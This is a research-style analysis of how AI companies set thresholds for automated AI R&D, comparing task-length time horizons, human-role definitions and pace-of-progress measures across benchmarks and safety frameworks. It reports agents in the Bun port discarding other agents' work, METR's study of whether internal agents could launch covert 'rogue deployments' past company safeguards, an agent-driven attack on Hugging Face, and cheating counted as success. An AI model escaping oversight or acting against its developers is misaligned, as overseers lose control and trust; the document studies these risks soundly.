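The fixed share depends on who is doing the work. An AI company studying its own models would not have to wait for access or outside review, but it would still have to train and test the models. Tom Cunningham, one of the players, suggested having agents predict colleagues' comments and experimental results, so that researchers could continue before the real ones arrived. Researchers could also start experiments they might not need. Both methods save calendar time but waste some labour. Running several projects at once would increase the research finished each month, even if each project still took six weeks.

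### The Bun port

Bun is a widely used tool for running and building JavaScript programs, and Anthropic has owned it since December 2025. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust without changing what it does. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the agents translated 535,496 lines of code and got the result to pass all of Bun's tests in 11 days. One engineer supervised about 50 automated workflows, with about 64 agents running at peak.

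Sumner guesses that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the port by hand. That is 36 person-months, or about 6,000 hours. If his guess is right, the agents cut the calendar time by a factor of about 33, but they did not necessarily do less work. Running 64 agents for all 264 hours would have taken almost 17,000 agent-hours, nearly three times the human figure. The true total was lower because 64 was the peak number of agents.

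Using AI for the port would still have cost only about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, compared with about $860,000 for 6,000 hours of an engineer's time at the rate Kwa and colleagues used for human experts. The comparison leaves out Sumner's own time.

Much of the work was easy to divide. The agents could translate the 1,448 files separately, and they later shared the work of fixing about 16,000 errors that prevented the code from compiling into a working program. But within two minutes of the first full run, some were using commands that hid or discarded other agents' unfinished changes. Sumner banned those commands and split the agents among four copies of the code. This was the kind of coordination problem Brooks described, but Sumner could remove most of it by editing the agents' instructions.

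Other steps had to happen in order, because nobody could test the program until it compiled. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took about two days and fixing the compiler errors about 12 hours. Getting the tests to run on one machine took another two days, and getting them to pass on every supported system took about three.

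The 11-day count also stops when Sumner added the new code to Bun's main version, before any general release. Anthropic first shipped it inside Claude Code on 17 June, 45 days after the port began. Willison (2026) found a version number in his own copy of Claude Code that supports this. The project therefore took about four times as long as the headline figure when measured to its first large-scale use. The port also introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed.

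Few projects are this well suited to agents. Bun already had more than a million automated checks, written in a language that did not have to change, and Sumner knew the code thoroughly. The Pragmatic Engineer considers both the checks and his knowledge of the code essential. Boehm's small-team formula gives about 1,760 person-months for developing a program this long, almost 50 times Sumner's guess for the port. The formula is meant for programs much shorter than half a million lines, but such a large difference again suggests that copying a program takes much less work than developing one.

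Sumner works for Anthropic, and nobody can check how long the port would have taken by hand. His guess could easily be too low, since The Pragmatic Engineer describes rewrites planned for nine months that take 18 months or more. Either way, the port is not evidence that any agent had a 6,000-hour horizon, because Sumner and the workflows divided the work into small pieces and the tests showed which pieces had failed.

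### Matching the measure to the danger

Labour is the best measure of what a dangerous project costs. A criminal group has to pay for its AI agents' working hours, and a rogue AI has to earn or steal enough to pay for its own. For AI agents, labour means agent-hours, priced at the cost of computing, because the person-hours humans would need for the same project can be several times higher or lower than the agent-hours.

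Calendar time determines how long anyone has to prevent harm. If intruders steal data three days after an attack begins, the defenders have three days whether the intruders used one agent or 700. The danger of automating AI R&D also comes from speed, since a tenfold speed-up would fit a year's progress into about five weeks. However, the calendar times of past projects include weekends, time spent on other jobs and slow decisions, which wouldn't necessarily delay an AI.

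Serial work limits how much time extra agents can save. Suppose a project takes a person 1,000 hours, and 200 of those hours are a chain of steps that each need the result of the one before. Agents that work four times as fast as people would need 50 hours for the chain. Twenty-five of them could split the other 800 hours of work and finish it in 8 hours, for a total of 58. With 250 agents, the total would still be about 51 hours. Faster agents would shorten the chain, but a two-week training run could be shortened only with more or faster computers.

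N should therefore depend on how a project can be divided. If one worker has to keep the whole project in mind, N is close to the total labour minus the time a team would spend on coordination. If the project splits as easily as the Bun port did, N is the length of its longest piece, and a threshold based on total labour would be reached far too late. In May 2026 METR could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so a 6,000-hour threshold would have given no warning of a 6,000-hour project that agents finished that month. Records of past projects rarely show how the hours were arranged, so someone who knows the work would have to estimate the longest piece.

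## Whether human duration predicts what AI agents can complete

An accurate estimate of how long a dangerous project takes a person helps set a threshold only if human time predicts whether an AI agent can do the work. Human time predicts this at least roughly on METR's own tasks, but much less well across different kinds of work. Several tests from 2026 also suggest that how a project is specified and judged can matter as much as its length.

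### The correlation on METR's tasks

Kwa and colleagues averaged the success rates of the AI models they tested on each task and compared the averages with the logarithm of human completion time. A straight line accounted for about 83% of the variation between tasks (R² = 0.83 in the paper's chart, about 0.80 in its text). The models also tended to succeed at the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.73. Some tasks therefore seem to be harder than others for AI models in general, and human completion time predicts much of the difference.

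But the 0.83 figure overstates how useful duration is for setting a threshold. The tasks run from one second to 30 hours, or about 17 doublings, and almost any sensible measure of length would do well over such a wide range. Tasks of 9 to 167 hours cover a range about a quarter as wide on a logarithmic scale. If tasks were spread evenly over each range, with the same scatter around the line everywhere, the line would account for only about 23% of the variation in this narrower range, rather than 83%. Part of the correlation comes from a sudden drop in success between METR's single-step tasks, which take seconds, and its longer ones, which come from other collections.

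These results cover models up to early 2025, but Fithian's 2026 analysis is broadly consistent with them. Together they are good evidence that human duration generally predicts which tasks of this kind AI agents can complete.

### Ord's constant failure rate

The philosopher Toby Ord has a simple explanation for why longer tasks fail more often. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, the idea is that a longer task has more steps, and an agent must get all of them right, so the chances of success multiply. If the risk of a ruinous mistake is the same for every hour of human work, the success rate falls like the amount of a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon h as its half-life:

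success probability = 2^(−t/h)

Under Ord's formula, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, whereas Kwa and colleagues measured it at only a sixth to a quarter. The formulas differ far more on long projects. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, Ord's formula gives about a 0.07% chance of completing a month of work, compared with 9% under METR's formula with β = 1.

A single failure rate for all tasks also cannot explain why GPT-5 always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at others of similar length. The rate could instead be constant within each task but different between tasks. Call it λ, and suppose that λ follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/h. The average success rate on tasks of length t is then:

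∫ h·e^(−hλ) · e^(−λt) dλ = h/(h + t), integrating over λ from 0 to infinity

This is METR's formula with β = 1. Ord's explanation is therefore compatible with METR's curve, because mistakes could build up at a steady rate within each project while that rate is much higher for some kinds of project than for others. A developer worried about a particular project would need to know its failure rate, which can't be determined from the number of hours the project takes a person.

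One result from 2026 fits poorly with the idea that every extra step adds risk. Koch and colleagues tested whether agents could reproduce results from published biology studies, and counted the steps of analysis between each result and the raw data. Averaged across 13 models, agents reproduced 30% of results one step away, 44% of those two steps away, and 24% of those three or more steps away. The one-step results may have been unusually hard because they required processing the raw data, and scores averaged 0.10 on studies with more than 100 GB of data, compared with 0.37 on those with less than 50 GB. A large dataset may add little to a scientist's working hours, since the computer does most of the extra work.

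### Differences between domains

In 2025, METR applied its method to nine existing benchmarks. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, mathematics contests and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to operate websites and ordinary desktop programs, so an agent that could handle 100-minute software tasks could handle tasks of this kind lasting only 1 to 2.5 minutes. The horizon for computer use was about two years behind but doubling at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled more slowly, in around 20 months.

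METR considers its estimate for OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, highly uncertain. The OSWorld paper found that inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures it examined. Few human workers have this problem, and human completion times would not reveal it. Clicking probably does not explain the whole gap, because agents did about as badly on WebArena, where they could read the structure of each web page.

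If the gap between software and computer use has stayed the same while the best software horizon has grown to 16 hours, the horizon for computer use is now about 10 to 24 minutes. But the gap may have narrowed. A leaderboard from Snorkel AI, a company that builds data and tests for AI models, lists Claude Opus 5 at 44% on the 108 long workflows of OSWorld 2.0. If those workflows typically take people more than half an hour, the gap is smaller than it was in 2025, but confirming this would require data on how long people take to complete them.

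Human time can also be a weak predictor of AI success within a domain. On METR's software tasks, each doubling of human time multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if that factor was below 1.28 for more than half of the models. The relationship was among the weakest for questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly when the video lasted under two minutes and 67% when it lasted half an hour to an hour. Video length is a poor measure of human time, though, because a person can skip through a long video to find the answer.

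Price is another poor substitute. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of about 1,400 freelance programming jobs for which clients paid over $1 million in total. METR found that the price of a job did not significantly predict whether o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, could do it. This surprised METR, because the jobs seem to need much the same skills as its own tasks. But clients may pay more because a job is urgent or unpleasant, so this result is only weak evidence about working hours. It is a reason not to estimate N from prices, such as what criminals charge for malware.

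### Work of the same length under different standards

Kwa and colleagues also rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messier than a test, such as limited resources, novelty and surroundings that change while the agent works. Among tasks that took people equally long, models did worse on the messier ones. They improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. These results support using human duration to forecast progress more than they support using it to set a threshold. The comparison covers only models from early 2025 or before.

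Newer models' scores also differ widely when the tasks stay the same and only the grading standard changes. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports a basic score and a "tasteful" score, which also counts design quality, for each model on the same set of programming tasks.

| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
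| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.5 has the best basic score and the worst tasteful score. People would presumably also take longer to write well-designed code, so human time might explain part of the drop. Under METR's formula with β = 1, it would explain all of GPT-5.5's drop only if good design took people seven times as long. For Claude Fable 5, the factor would be about two, so no single human time can explain both results.

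### Tests at project length

Epoch AI and METR announced MirrorCode, a benchmark in which AI agents rebuild existing programs, in April 2026 and released it in full in June. The agent gets documentation and example tests, and it can run the original program on any input to see what it does. It solves a task only if its program gives exactly the same output as the original on every test, and each program has hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch AI hides about a third of them so that an agent cannot pass by memorising the answers.

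Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, at 56%. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The best-known result involves gotree, the 16,000-line biology toolkit that Epoch AI believes would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, but this does not strictly count as a solution because, according to Epoch AI, the best versions failed one of 2,001 tests, on a rarely used command.

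According to the benchmark's paper, quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run and four more had a run above 99%. Opus 4.7 also rebuilt pkl, a configuration language with 61,000 lines of code. The hardest program was ruff, which checks and formats Python code. Size still mattered. Every model could reliably rebuild the small programs but, according to The Decoder, none solved any in the largest group.

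The models had probably seen some of the original code in training. Epoch AI doubts that memory explains most of the results, because agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed at some that did. A commenter on Epoch AI's newsletter objected that most of the programs are collections of separate, fairly standard functions. If so, rebuilding one is more like doing many short tasks than one long task. The agent still has to devise a structure that holds the functions together, but the estimate of 2 to 17 weeks may make gotree look harder than it is for an AI.

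Agents did worse on *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 20 projects that include building a C compiler, translating the server-management system Kubernetes into another programming language, and making a working copy of the chat service Slack. The people who wrote the tasks estimated that they would take a human from 40 to 400 hours, or about a quarter of a working month to nearly two and a half. Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and agent software, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, five times on each project. None succeeded in more than 30% of its attempts.

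Human time predicts this result fairly well. Under METR's formula with β = 1, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would succeed 29% of the time on a 40-hour project and 4% of the time on a 400-hour one. But agents had only 2 to 10 hours per attempt and were not told the limit. Opus 4.7's 14-hour run on gotree would have exceeded the limit for every one of these projects. Timeouts made up 31% of the 526 failures that Desai and colleagues classified, so the low scores are partly due to the agents' speed.

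Their records also suggest that the risk of failure is not constant during a run. Some agents repeated the same action many times in a row. Claude Code succeeded in 42% of the runs with the least repetition, but in only 3% of those with the most. An agent that starts repeating itself is probably already stuck, and it is much less likely to finish than its running time alone would suggest.

Agents also struggle to extend programs they wrote themselves. *Multi-step SWE* (November 2026) tests this with 69 projects. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced that September, solved 10.1% of them (95% interval: 5.8% to 15.2%). It solved about 17% of the projects that required making code faster but only 4% of those that required upgrading to a new version.

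*DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), another November benchmark, uses professional work outside programming. Thirteen experts supplied material from real projects that had lasted weeks to months, such as a financial investigation before a deal, a set of legal contracts and a drug safety report. The researchers turned this material into 11 projects with 150 subtasks. Almost two thirds of the input files arrive after the project has begun, and agents have to revise their earlier work as facts and clients' wishes change.

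Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score on the finished projects, at 65.0 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 63.7. Every system scored 11 to 19 points lower on the final package than on its subtasks. In one project, an agent learned that a payment was smaller than it had assumed. It wrote the correct figure in a note about the change but left the old figure in the schedule that later calculations used. An accountant who noticed the error could fix it in a minute.

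Agents sometimes recovered from their mistakes, which contradicts the assumption in the simplest version of Ord's account that one failed step always ruins a project. In a fraud investigation, Claude Opus 5 failed to submit a required workbook and scored zero for that subtask. It found the omission during the next subtask, rebuilt the workbook with 3,327 transactions, and finished with 84.1, the best score on that project.

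| Test | Work | Human time | Basis for the human time | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCode | Rebuilding 25 programs | 2 to 17 weeks for gotree; months for the hardest | Developers' judgement | 56% solve rate, Claude Opus 4.7 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 software projects | 40 to 400 hours | Task writers' estimates | Below 30% of attempts |
| DeliverBench | 11 professional projects | Weeks to months | Calendar time of the original projects | 65.0 out of 100, Claude Opus 5 |

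None of these human times comes from a timed attempt. DeliverBench also reports its times in calendar time, so the table cannot show whether agents do worse on non-programming projects than on programming projects that take the same number of hours. An AI model graded the agents' work on DeliverBench, although it agreed with experts on 93% of the 478 decisions they checked.

### Why precise checks lengthen the horizon

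Agents have completed some work that takes people weeks, such as rebuilding the software package gotree, when it was precisely specified and easy to check. They fail at much shorter work that lacks those qualities. The agent running Anthropic's office shop sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up on promising research ideas after small, weak experiments.

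Ord's account helps to explain why. If an agent makes mistakes that could ruin a project at a constant rate, but tests let it catch and repair 19 out of every 20, the rate of ruinous mistakes falls to a twentieth of what it was and the horizon becomes 20 times as long. This happens to match Redwood Research's estimate of how much longer horizons are on easily checked software tasks. Tests don't help with mistakes they cannot detect, such as answering the wrong research question.

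Another reason, according to METR, is that developers can easily train models on tasks that are cheap to run and score. Agents may therefore be better at such work from the start, as well as better at correcting it.

Good tests alone are not enough for agents to succeed. Most SWE-Marathon projects give the agent some tests to use while it works, and programs do most of the final scoring, but agents still failed at least 70% of the time. Desai and colleagues found signs of inadequate checking in 524 of the 526 failures they classified. In MirrorCode, an agent unsure how its program should behave can run the original to find out, while someone copying Slack from a description has no complete answer to compare with.

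The dangerous projects differ in how easily an agent can check its progress. An intruder usually knows at once whether a password works, and an AI researcher can measure whether a change makes training faster. It takes much longer to find out whether a research direction is worth pursuing or whether a bank has become suspicious of an account. An agent might therefore complete a month-long cyber operation well before it could complete a month-long research project or run a covert business for a month.

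### Duration compared with other single measures

These results count against using one duration for every kind of work, but no other single number clearly predicts success better. Price and video length did worse, and so did the number of analysis steps in the biology studies. The amount of computing an agent uses is also a poor guide to whether it will succeed. When Desai and colleagues compared attempts at the same project, the fifth of attempts that used the most computing succeeded 8.3% of the time, compared with 11.3% for the fifth that used the least. In DeliverBench, Claude Opus 5 took five times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol but scored only 1.3 points higher.

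Difficulty estimated directly from AI results, as in the BRIDGE method, should predict other AI results better than human time does, but the estimate comes too late to give a warning. The main advantage of human time as a threshold is that people can estimate it for a project that no AI has completed.

Within one kind of work, tasks that take people longer are usually harder for AI. This is true of METR's software tasks, competitive programming problems and, broadly, the programs in MirrorCode. A developer can use this pattern if its test tasks resemble the dangerous project in domain and in how easily the agent can check its work.

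Ignoring these differences could cause very large errors. If Redwood Research's factor of 20 applies, an agent with a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks has a horizon of 320 hours, almost two working months, on easily checked software. If the gap METR found in 2025 still applies, the same agent's horizon for operating websites and desktop programs is less than half an hour. It would then be past a one-month threshold on the software work but short of it by a factor of at least 400 when operating websites and desktop programs.

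## Replacing a human role compared with completing a task of fixed length

No single duration suits every kind of work, so a developer might do better to define its threshold by the job it worries about than by a number of hours. AI companies have mostly done this in their safety frameworks. Their current thresholds for AI R&D automation refer to a researcher, a team or the pace of research, and none gives a task length.

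### How the companies word their thresholds

A safety framework is a company's published account of which AI abilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers that had published one. Companies often revise these documents. Anthropic put four versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026.

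Anthropic has defined its thresholds first by task duration, then by a human role, and then by an effect. It started with a checkpoint of two-to-eight-hour tasks. By March 2025, according to Anthropic's (2026) change log, it had two thresholds for AI R&D. The lower was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. The higher was a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", meaning much faster growth in training computing power, with better methods counted as extra computing power. Crossing the lower threshold obliged Anthropic to identify the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

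Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy. The new threshold is AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic specified that this means doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity, as some readers had thought it could mean. Doubling overall progress is probably harder, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers. Anthropic's notes on the two later versions list no change to this threshold.

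OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI requires safeguards at the Critical level even while a model is in development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on this version, notes that OpenAI had not yet specified these safeguards.

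Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, also has two levels. A model reaches the acceleration level once its use has led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the automation level if it can take over all the work of "any team" of Google researchers whose job is to improve AI, at about the same total cost.

| Framework and level | Role | Effect | Compared with |
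|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025, lower | Entry-level remote researcher | None | The human researcher |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | None | Two years of progress in one | 2018–2024 |
| OpenAI, April 2025, High | Mid-career research engineer, as an assistant | None | Researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, April 2025, Critical | Superhuman research scientist | A new generation in a fifth of the time | 2024 |
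| Google, April 2026, acceleration | None | Substantially faster progress | "Historical rates" |
| Google, April 2026, automation | Any team improving AI at Google | None | The team's cost |

Google's condition about cost is useful, because an AI that could do a team's work for a hundred times the price would change little. But "any team" could mean every team or at least one, and AI could meet those two standards years apart.

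### What a job contains that a task does not

A test task comes with instructions, ends at a known point and gets a score. A researcher's working year of about 2,000 hours could in principle be divided into 250 eight-hour tasks, but someone has to decide what those tasks are. Researchers choose what to work on, drop plans that new results have made pointless, find out whether a colleague has already tried something, and recover from setbacks. They also learn over the course of the year. An agent might pass all 250 tasks separately and still be unable to replace the researcher, because it could not choose the tasks or remember what it had learned from them. The agent in Anthropic's office shop failed in this way when handling discounts.

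The part of a job that AI does worst can also limit how much AI speeds up the whole job. Kwa built a model that uses the amount of code Anthropic's researchers produce to estimate how much AI speeds them up. A reader of the model worked through a case in which tasks other than coding take half of a researcher's time and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of that other work. In that case, even instant coding would at most double the researcher's output. The company would still need its researchers even if the agent's time horizon on coding tasks were several years.

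AI R&D automation is dangerous because AI research could speed up enormously once it no longer depends on people. The best argument for role thresholds is that they describe that situation directly. Nobody has to estimate the threshold task length, N, or guess how well test results carry over to messier work. If agents remain poor at setting priorities, they won't cross the role threshold, however long their measured time horizons become.

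However, naming a role does not specify how independently the AI must work. Kwa asked whether an AI with a three-year horizon would get feedback from a manager or work alone, and the same question applies to an AI that replaces a human role.

Filling a human role on a three-year project could require a very different agent from completing the whole project as a single task. Three years is about 6,000 working hours. If a manager checks the work and redirects it once a week, the agent never works alone for more than about 40 hours. The whole project is 150 times as long, or a little over seven doublings. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every four months, closing that gap would take almost two and a half years. The real gap is probably smaller, because an agent in its third year would have to build on everything it had done before, and a weekly meeting could not convey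 all of that.

An entry-level researcher always has a supervisor, so an AI needs only the ability to work under supervision to replace that researcher. OpenAI's High level describes an assistant, which also implies supervision. Google's automation level requires more independence because a team makes many of its own decisions, but a Google team still answers to managers who decide its purpose.

### Judging whether an AI fills a role

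Companies cannot employ a model for a year before deciding whether it is safe to use, so they combine short tests, staff opinions and their own judgement. They rely more on judgement when the role is vaguely defined. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI has never explained what separates a "superhuman research-scientist" from today's models, which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks. It also points out that self-improvement was the only tracked danger in OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.5 with no outside evaluator. OpenAI profits from continuing development, so it has an incentive to conclude that the threshold has not been crossed. This does not show that OpenAI misjudged GPT-5.5, but outsiders would have had difficulty proving such a mistake.

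Google gives a reasonable argument for relying on inside evidence. When it tests for misuse, it has to assume that attackers may try harder than its own testers to get dangerous work out of a model. But it does not expect anyone else to put much more effort into machine learning research than it does, so it can treat its own progress as evidence about its models. However, only Google can see that progress in full, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, concludes that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

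A threshold based on task length is much easier to test than one based on replacing a human role. An evaluator can publish the task length, the tasks and the required success rate in advance, then test a new model within days, and another evaluator can repeat the test. The results also form a trend that shows roughly when later models will reach the threshold, whereas it is unclear what it would mean for a model to be 60% of an entry-level researcher. If the threshold turns out to be wrong, critics can say by how much.

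Task-based tests have these advantages only while they are hard enough to measure what models can do. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic was less confident than before in rating the risk from automated R&D as low, because models had become too good for its best task-based tests. METR had the same problem measuring time horizons above 16 hours.

A framework can use both kinds of threshold. Google already sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its main levels, to warn that a model may reach one before the next full assessment. A task duration would work well as an alert threshold, since an alert only has to come early enough for the company to examine the role more closely.

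### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* defines this as a system that can carry out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Although the name describes a role, OpenAI defines it by task length, and the definition includes an answer to Kwa's question.

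At eight hours a day, "a few days" is roughly 24 to 40 hours, slightly more than the 20 hours that METR judged too short for a tenfold speed-up. The definition includes no success rate, and OpenAI rated the result itself. The success rates it reported in October for shorter tasks imply about 18% on a 24-hour task if the same curve continues, though staff may choose multi-day tasks that suit the agents better. Still, "can do tasks of a few days" probably does not mean that the agents usually succeed. A company would not keep a human intern who finished one assignment in five, but an AI intern with that record could be useful because the company can run many attempts at low cost and discard the failures.

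The word "intern" also suggests someone who learns on the job and may become a full researcher at the end of it, but OpenAI's definition requires neither. Its next goal, due by March 2028, is an AI researcher that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That wording specifies no duration, so outsiders will find the goal harder to check than the intern goal.

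### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic measures how much of its AI R&D Claude leads while people supervise. In a September 2026 post about measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. A model might rate the work of similar models too generously, which would make the 26% too high. Such generosity is less likely to explain the rise, unless it increased a lot in six months.

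The index's implications for human jobs are less clear. Suppose people lead 100 units of work in February. If Claude takes over 26 of them, its share is 26% and people have about a quarter less to do. But if people keep leading all 100 and Claude leads 35 new ones that nobody would have attempted before, its share is also 26%, even though it has replaced no one.

Even if Claude had taken over 26% of the old work and needed no human time for it, the research could become at most 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast, assuming the other 74% took as long as before. On the same assumption, an index of this kind would have to reach at least 90% for a tenfold speed-up.

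### The doubling test

Anthropic's current threshold concerns the pace of progress, so the relevant evidence is how fast its models are improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this using the company's internal data. Anthropic combines benchmark scores into a single scale, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on this scale since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

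That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two of METR's own reservations. The scale measures tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster.

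Anthropic's staff gave a much higher estimate in informal polls, saying that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a company equally. If Anthropic had still interpreted its threshold in terms of researchers' productivity, these polls would have put the company far past a doubling.

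Different baselines also make the threshold hard to apply. Anthropic's policy compares progress with 2018–2024, while METR compared it with March 2024 to October 2025. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. This may be consistent with METR's finding, because METR tentatively attributes only about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the increase, and the pace without that extra help would be 1.18. AI would then be making research about 1.6 times as fast.

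People who read the same policy disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thought it had already crossed the one for "dramatic acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) said only that it was plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report on where the company stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A numerical threshold can evidently be almost as open to interpretation as one defined by a human role.

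Measuring an effect also gives late warning, because progress has to speed up before anyone can detect it, and outsiders find out even later. Anthropic's published estimate for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released.

OpenAI has proposed a simpler measure of pace. *AI #196*, by thezvi (November 2026), reports that OpenAI published how its models' perplexity after pretraining had improved over time and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Companies already calculate it, so it is harder to dispute than a judgement about whether AI can replace a human role. But it covers only one stage of training and does not show whether people or AI systems produced the improvement.

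### Outside reviews of Anthropic's judgement

METR has twice reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk from automated R&D is small. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, though METR did not claim that the risk was high. METR had also seen unpublished material, so it was better informed than an ordinary reader.

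In its review of the August report, METR agreed that the risk was low but doubted that the models were still below the early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come before serious danger. A company should report its threshold decision separately from its estimate of risk, because if it reports only "low risk", it could pass its own warning level without telling anyone.

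The reviews depend on Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed another part of the August document, but it removed nothing. Anthropic defended its redactions to the November assessment of research speed by saying, plausibly, that the evidence could help other developers go faster. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, had the power to request an external review of the August report but had not used it.

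### What agents could do inside a particular company

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* takes a third approach, which requires neither a task length nor a human role. METR asked whether the agents working inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning the models write while they work. They also told METR how they used and monitored the models.

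METR divided the question into means (what harmful actions the agents can take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the company's safeguards would stop them). Agents with the same time horizon could be much more dangerous in a company that gives them wide access and seldom checks their work than in one that watches them closely, but a threshold based on task duration or human role would treat the two companies the same.

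METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months. The July attack on Hugging Face grew out of an evaluation that people had started, so it doesn't quite match what METR described, but it supports METR's view that agents might act together against their developers' wishes.

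This approach has drawbacks that a published test does not. Any of the four companies could have left the exercise without the public finding out, and they could remove or anonymise information about themselves. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers cannot tell which one had the weakest safeguards. The findings depend on each company's models and monitoring at the time, so they begin to go out of date as soon as either changes. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

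## How far a threshold moves when the duration estimates change

A company that still wants a threshold in hours has to allow for errors in both the estimated length of the dangerous project (N) and the AI's measured time horizon. The distance to the threshold is the ratio of N to that horizon. If N is twice as long as the company thought, the AI is twice as far from the threshold, and the same is true if the AI's horizon is half as long as measured.

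### Six sources of uncertainty

| Source | Example of the difference | Factor | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's context | A newcomer to the code instead of its maintainer | 5 to 18 on short fixes, perhaps close to 1 on long projects | N |
| Estimation error | A forecast instead of a timed attempt | Up to 4 either way for most forecasts | N and the lengths of test tasks |
| Project boundary | A full research paper, with its share of abandoned work, instead of a short paper from a supplied idea | About 8 | N |
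| Reliability | 80% success instead of 50% | 4 to 6 | The AI's horizon |
| Domain | Easily checked software instead of METR's usual tasks | About 20 | The AI's horizon |
| Scoring of the AI | Counting cheating as success instead of failure | At least 24 | The AI's horizon |

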